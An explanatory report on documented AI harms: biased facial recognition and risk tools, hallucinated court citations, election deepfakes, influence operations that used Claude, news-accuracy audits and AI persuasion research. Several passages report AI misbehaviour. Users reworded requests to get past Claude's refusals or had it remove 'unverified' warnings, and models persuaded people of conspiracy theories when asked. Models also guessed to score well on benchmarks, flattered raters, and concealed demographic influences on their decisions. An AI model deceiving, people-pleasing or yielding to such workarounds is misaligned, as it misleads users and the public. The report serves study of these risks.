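The figure for White volunteers probably comes from a single false match, so the exact ratio between groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The people at risk are those whose custody photographs the software wrongly returns, not the person police are trying to identify.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then found the right person in only 92 percent of searches. Police had already adopted a stricter threshold to reduce the bias, then successfully lobbied to reverse it after the share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56 to 14 percent, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Some of the lost matches would have been innocent people, so this drop overstates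 how many correct matches the police lost.

The government says that a trained operator and an investigator check every potential match, and that police never act on a match alone. The laboratory did not test how well those checks work. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

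Better software exists. The police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no mistakes over a range of thresholds and therefore showed no difference between groups. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, so the software may do worse on poor security-camera pictures.

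The National Physical Laboratory also tested Corsight, a live system that compares passersby with a watchlist. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) rates the system as equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, so its fairness depends on the setting. The favorable rating is also weaker than it sounds, because only three volunteers set off false alerts at 55, even against an enlarged watchlist. None of the three was White, but with so few errors the test could not have detected a modest bias.

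### The COMPAS dispute and its formula

Sometimes people agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether a system is biased. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined its scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 percent of White defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that similar shares of the Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant much the same thing for both groups.

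Both were right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why, with a formula that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend. This was Northpointe's measure.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to rate high-risk.
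- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high-risk anyway. This was ProPublica's measure.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both of two groups, but half of group A reoffends and only 40 percent of group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers work out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
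| Reoffenders rated high-risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Others rated high-risk (40% of all high-risk ratings) | about 217 | about 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Someone who would not reoffend is much more likely to get a high-risk rating in group A than in the other group, even though the rating is equally trustworthy in both. The developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 29 percent, but the group's FNR or PPV would have to change. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 57 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If the FNR stayed the same, the PPV for group A would have to rise to 0.69, and a high-risk rating would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

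So when base rates differ, a tool cannot equalize all three measures unless it is perfect. A perfect tool makes no errors that could fall unevenly on different groups, which is why Idemia's software could show no difference between them in the British test.

An audit can measure all of these rates, but it cannot determine which of them ought to be equal. That depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, and on who should bear the risk of error. It is also hard to check whether the base rates are right, because courts have data on arrests rather than on crimes committed. If police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, that group's measured base rate will be too high, and an audit that relies on the same arrest records will contain the same error.

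### What mitigation has achieved

The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to discriminate. This worked in Karvonen and Marks's simple tests but often failed once they added realistic detail. Asking a model to explain its decisions did not expose the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its written reasoning for any of them.

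Employers can also remove names. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* concludes that hiding demographic information can help, but recommends that employers keep monitoring the results for each group. Other details can still reveal a candidate's demographic group. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names but added membership in a college alumni network, models favored candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black. Derek Mobley's résumé also names Morehouse, but the experiment does not show how Workday's software treated him.

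Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model itself. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference as the model's internal signal for race. They found a signal for gender in the same way. While the model screened résumés, they held both signals at the midpoint between the groups so that neither could sway the decision.

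In the four models they treated, this typically reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the college was the only hint of race. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's inner workings, so a company can use it on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but not on one it can reach only through a developer's website or app.

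Sometimes the best way to reduce bias is to change what the algorithm predicts. Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's developer to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which cut their measure of bias by 84 percent.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but reviewers can adopt the software's bias. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose among job candidates of different races. They showed little bias when they worked alone, but their choices shifted to match a simulated AI's biased recommendations.

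## Recorded cases of false and deceptive AI output

By October 2026, courts had found in more than 2,000 cases that lawyers or litigants had relied on material invented by AI. Most of these seem to be mistakes. But governments, political campaigns and hired firms have also used AI to deceive people on purpose. American campaigns spent far more on AI-made ads in 2026 than in 2024. It is much less clear how many people the deliberate fakes misled, or whether their makers needed AI to mislead them.

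### Errors nobody intended

The first widely publicized court case involving false AI output was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer used ChatGPT for research and in March 2023 filed a brief citing court decisions that the airline's lawyers could not find. ChatGPT had invented six of them. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the six was real, the answer was yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether the decisions existed.

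Willison (2025) admitted in *AI Hallucination Cases* to having naively hoped the story would teach other lawyers to avoid the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 121 cases when beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* described it. By late December 2025 it had about 712, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology company. The count had tripled in less than ten months, though some of the growth may come from judges checking citations more carefully.

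Judges complain that fake citations distract them from the real dispute. One state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Businesses can also be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, however, and refused to pay. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The false answer may have come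 from older, scripted software rather than an LLM. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

Mistaken health advice from AI can harm people. In 2025, doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in the hospital.

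The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for one of those purposes.

### Deepfakes in elections

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the recording, $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's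 *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the call's impact is unclear, since it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them to ask them not to vote.

In the 2026 midterms, party organizations published deepfakes under their own names. On March 11 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, posted an ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to read his old social media posts aloud. PolitiFact (2026) reported that the posts were real but the footage was fake. The ad carried the label "AI-generated" in small type that The Express Tribune (2026) called easy to miss.

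In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins's campaign released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff mocking farmers. An ad from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Most of the voters interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* said they could not tell when an ad used AI. Some ads were openly absurd. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes one in which an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, a candidate in Ohio, turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. Rahmanan suggests that campaigns may now care as much about getting people to watch and share such ads as about changing anyone's mind.

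Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*), so AI-generated ads made up less than 3 percent of the total.

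The spending total includes ads that used AI only to enhance real material, so it does not measure deception. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 AI ads by early September, and 69 percent of them had no disclaimer about AI. No federal law requires one. At least 29 states have restricted or banned AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

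### Influence operations that used Claude

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion, usually by people who hide their identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described nine influence operations that had used Claude. Anthropic rated most of them on the six-point Breakout Scale, where one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform.

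| Operation | What Claude did | Audience it reached | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Turned pro-Russian talking points into radio scripts and posts, and drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia | Listeners to a daily local radio station, plus readers of Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites, run by a French advertising agency | Wrote new articles and slanted versions of real ones, in about 20 languages | Few real readers, as far as Anthropic could see | 2 |
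| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, run by a Turkish company | Built tools for targeting voters and managing about 1,000 fake accounts, and rewrote news stories | No sign of an audience beyond its own accounts | 2 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote articles, captions and voiceover scripts | The existing audiences of outlets such as Sputnik and RT | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned groups | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and invented personas, and turned government bulletins into posts | Followers of channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
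| Fake news supporting the Awami League, a party in Bangladesh | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for online videos | Viewers of several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Imitated a real activist in live conversations, and helped to produce posts and videos | The activist's contacts, and audiences of the group's own media | 2 |
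| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote and polished posts in batches of 50 to look like ordinary citizens' views | No real people, in Anthropic's judgment | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, testimony for the United Nations and files on European lawmakers | Unconfirmed, though about 300 fake accounts spread its messages on several platforms | 3 |

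The ratings describe how far content traveled, not how many people believed it. The Bangladeshi operation got a three because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wide audience. In the Malaysian case, the company's own software recorded millions of views and other interactions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. In the Emirati case, Anthropic says in its overview that someone delivered ghostwritten testimony at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but says in the case study that it could not confirm any testimony reached its intended audience.

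Operators used Claude mainly for labor. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, and its operators sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. In Bangladesh, one person, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", ran the whole operation using 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested stories in fixed batches.

Operators of the MEK-linked network had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with people who knew him. As far as Anthropic knows, those people did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

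Some falsehoods came from the user rather than the model. In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Claude also refused some requests, including one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Other users got around a refusal by rewording their requests.

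Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the largest real audiences were those that radio and television stations already had. Deceiving an established news outlet is another way to find readers. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Real outlets published some of the stories.

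### The dispute over effect

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. They examined all 78 cases in the magazine *WIRED*'s list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he typed. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were political deception.

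They then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. People who wanted to deceive voters often did not use AI. One video slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words, and another cut the word "not" from a statement by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election.

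Their explanation is that the supply of false stories was never the main constraint. A fake still has to reach people, and AI does not make that cheaper. Those who believe it mostly agree with its message already, so a crude fake is enough for them, and a better one will not persuade the other side. The researchers say this argument may fit best in polarized countries with close races, where each side can already reach voters. VICE (2024) reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, also found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections.

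*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the scarcity of deceptive fakes. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If this is right, their restraint could disappear once campaigns decide they can get away with deepfakes. The open use of deepfakes by American party organizations in 2026 suggests that some already have.

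Other critics say that counting deceived voters misses the larger harm. If people know that any video could be fake, they may stop believing real ones, and a politician caught on camera can dismiss the recording as AI. Researchers call this second effect the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this danger is real but treat it as a separate problem. According to Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen called political deepfakes a profound threat to democracy because voters have no realistic way to recognize them. Asking a chatbot may not help, since most of the chatbots tested by Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

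So far, the evidence that AI damages trust consists mostly of worries and expectations. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts say voters might start to doubt what is real. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials fear AI content will undermine confidence in the voting process. In a Marist poll in March 2026, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll did not measure whether people later rejected true information, and publicity about deepfakes could itself have made respondents more suspicious.

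The 2026 elections weaken part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case. They argued that distribution was the hard part, but a party committee can buy distribution, and campaigns did so for AI ads on a large scale in 2026. Their cost estimates also fit a single video better than thousands of articles in 20 languages or a month of conversations in someone else's style. But the influence operations mostly failed to find an audience, which is consistent with their argument.

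None of this shows that AI changed how people voted. In a Utah Valley University experiment, deepfakes swayed opinions as effectively as real media (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*), but the experiment did not compare elections with and without deepfakes. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote in October that the ads' electoral impact was not yet known, and Bode and Groome still considered AI's effectiveness an open question two weeks after the vote. Campaign deepfakes can also backfire. Talarico answered them with ads accusing Paxton of lying, and labeled another of his ads "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical*.

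### What incident lists miss

As with biased decisions, many errors are never recorded. Courts are unusually good at catching invented citations because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look them up. But Charlotin counts only filings that a court has ruled on, so a lawyer who quietly withdraws a fake citation may never appear in the database. A case in which someone follows bad medical advice and recovers at home is even less likely to be recorded.

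Developers' threat reports are incomplete in a different way. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use other companies' models or what an operation does with content once it leaves Anthropic's platform. It also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. Nobody may be monitoring a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

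Reporting is also uneven. About two-thirds of Charlotin's cases are American, which could reflect more AI use by American lawyers, more lawsuits, or records that are easier to search. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute that started collecting earlier than *WIRED*, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections, compared with *WIRED*'s 78 cases. One of *WIRED*'s supposed AI fakes turned out to be a video with a hired actor. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads partly through news reports and disclaimers, and says it surely misses some because undisclosed AI can be hard to detect.

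Some entries also assume the harm they are supposed to document. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) says the ads "are eroding voter trust", but whether they do is disputed.

Like the court records on bias, these lists lack a comparison with what would have happened without AI. They leave out deception by older methods, so they cannot show whether AI has added to the total or replaced those methods. The News Literacy Project's count of cheap fakes comes closer because it covers both AI and older methods, but it does not measure how many people believed the fakes.

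## Measuring how often AI misinforms and how well it persuades

Researchers measure how often chatbots get things wrong by asking them fixed sets of questions and counting the errors, because lists of incidents cannot show an error rate. On hard factual questions, the best models improved greatly between late 2025 and late 2026. They still make many errors on the news, and audits show no clear trend. In persuasion experiments, AI has moved people toward false beliefs about as far as toward true ones, unless training or instructions kept the model truthful.

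### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to the two stages of a model's training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person with a birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

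Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting test, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it would be fairly likely to write it. The model's error rate in writing is then at least about twice its error rate in sorting. If it sorts birthdays no better than a coin toss, it gets half of them wrong, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. In a related result, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Both results hold even without the many errors found in real training text.

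Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and it could in principle learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even one with a 1 percent chance earns more on average than abstaining.

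The researchers propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining earns zero, a model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain.

| How sure the model is | Expected points, no penalty | Expected points, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
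| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In general, a penalty of t/(1−t) points makes guessing worthwhile only for a model that is more than t sure. For a threshold of 75 percent, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, apparently by mistake.)

This explains why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a mathematical argument that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The other is that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them, which can teach a model to please users at the expense of accuracy. Encouragingly, larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they seem to have much of the information they would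 need to abstain.

Web search helps, but a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing if the test does not penalize errors.

### Audits of news answers

One of the broadest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. In June and July 2025 their journalists marked more than 3,000 answers and found a significant issue in 45 percent of them. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the user.

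The 45 percent figure includes answers with problems other than false information. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 percent of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20 percent. According to beSpacific, Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

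The journalists who marked the answers also worked for organizations with a stake in the result. Broadcasters lose readers when people get their news from a chatbot, and the EBU used the findings to press regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. This does not make their marks wrong, and journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents their own reporting. But scoring ordinary news articles or search results by the same standard would provide a useful comparison.

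NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a narrower test. Its researchers take 10 false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts for each, according to Euronews (2025). One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With ten chatbots, that makes 300 answers. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

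The same results can support a more favorable conclusion. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts, and a year later they declined none, as more of them could search the web. The share of prompts on which they corrected the falsehood therefore also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the prompts they answered, the share on which they repeated the falsehood rose from 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the rise from 18 to 35 percent across all prompts.

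| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives the June figures, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July. The rate of false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. Each round tests only 10 claims, so one claim that fools every chatbot adds 10 points to the result. Individual chatbots' scores are even less certain. Claude's August score of 10 percent, the best according to The Decoder, represents three answers out of 30.

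NewsGuard's rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because every question concerns a known falsehood and a third of the prompts are written in the role of a propagandist. English speakers may get better answers than other people. In an audit of seven languages by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), published in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, chatbots repeated the falsehood or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

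Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI handles the news, used a much larger and more varied set of questions in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 percent of 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT made errors in 9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 25 percent, Claude in 41 percent and Grok in 43 percent. Claude had nearly the worst score here after having the best in NewsGuard's test, perhaps partly because NewsGuard checks whether a chatbot accepts one large falsehood, while Forum AI counts any mistake, including a stock price that is off by a few dollars.

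Forum AI also used AI to grade answers, adjusting its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of human experts 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to show that Grok made more errors than ChatGPT, but judges that disagree with the experts on one answer in seven could by themselves produce much of a 9 percent error rate.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public broadcaster NPR, comes closest of the audits to measuring whether people should worry about switching to chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

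NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left the false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Scoring the answers is hard. One from Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story to a French magazine that had never published it, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story.

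### Whether error rates are falling

The clearest improvement is on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalizes guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It asks difficult factual questions from many fields, which models must answer from memory. A model's net score rises by a point for each right answer, falls by a point for each wrong one, and stays the same when the model declines. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 25 percent, because it guessed wrong on 10 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly.

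In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark. The top score reached 33 in spring 2026 and 44 in the autumn. Over the same period the highest accuracy rose from 57 to 67 percent, and by late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent. A revision of the test may account for part of that last increase, but is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

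A low hallucination rate is useful only in a model that also knows a lot. The lowest rate on the spring leaderboard was 17 percent. By late 2026 Gemini 4 had a rate of 4 percent, which is impressive for a leading model. But a tiny model had a rate of 1 percent in the autumn, probably because it declined to answer almost every question. The most accurate model on the late-2026 leaderboard did not have the lowest hallucination rate.

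News audits show no such progress. The EBU found some improvement over an earlier BBC study and hoped to repeat its test regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for January 2026, between the rates for the previous July and August. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026 but did not publish the rate on its public page. NPR's result looks better than most of these, but it is not comparable with NewsGuard's because NPR's questions included no attempts to get around safeguards.

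News may be harder because a model cannot have learned this week's events in training, and false stories can spread online before anyone has published a correction. Outdated knowledge is a related problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum. But some answers presented old policies as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Full Fact plans to publish further rounds over the next year, which could provide the missing trend.

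### What makes AI persuasive

A chatbot's wrong answer may mislead someone by accident. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examined what happens when a chatbot tries to change people's minds. Its participants were 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

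Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. They then talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message written by one.

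Tailoring arguments to each person, a method of AI persuasion that many people fear, added less than one point in every test. Information mattered far more. When researchers told models to use facts and evidence, the models moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

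The March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 percent of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points. It would make 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 percent) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

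The experiments suggest that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing in more claims, perhaps because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. More persuasive models also aren't always less accurate. Among models with the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

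Another LLM checked most of the claims and may have made errors, but on a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good is a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it to an AI model, which argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

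The method also works on recent events, where there is less evidence to draw on. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), participants discussed theories about the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. On a 100-point scale, these conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and by about 6 points more than a plain list of facts did.

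*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a model that argued either for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results, so its safeguards made little difference. Participants also rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than the model that argued against them.

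When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank sharply, to 4.6 points, while the model remained about as good at debunking. In some conversations it began to list true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining rise probably came from true statements that the model selected or arranged to mislead. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss this.

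This appears to conflict with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that extra falsehoods did not make a model more persuasive. The different topics may explain the discrepancy. Both sides of a political issue such as taxation have real facts to cite, but Costello and colleagues classed 91 percent of their participants' theories as false, so a model that had to be truthful had much less material.

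Newer models differed sharply when asked to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests, but three of the four leading developers in the test had not.

### From paid participants to voters

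When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original persuasive effect remained. No one knows how long a conspiracy belief caused by an AI would last, because Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims immediately, as research ethics required. The correction left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start, but in ordinary life people don't get an immediate, detailed rebuttal after a misleading conversation.

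Attention is a bigger obstacle. Participants in the British study could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but most kept talking, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. However, they had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in their own time. Many of the influence operations that Anthropic found had trouble getting anyone to read their posts, which takes less attention than a nine-minute argument.

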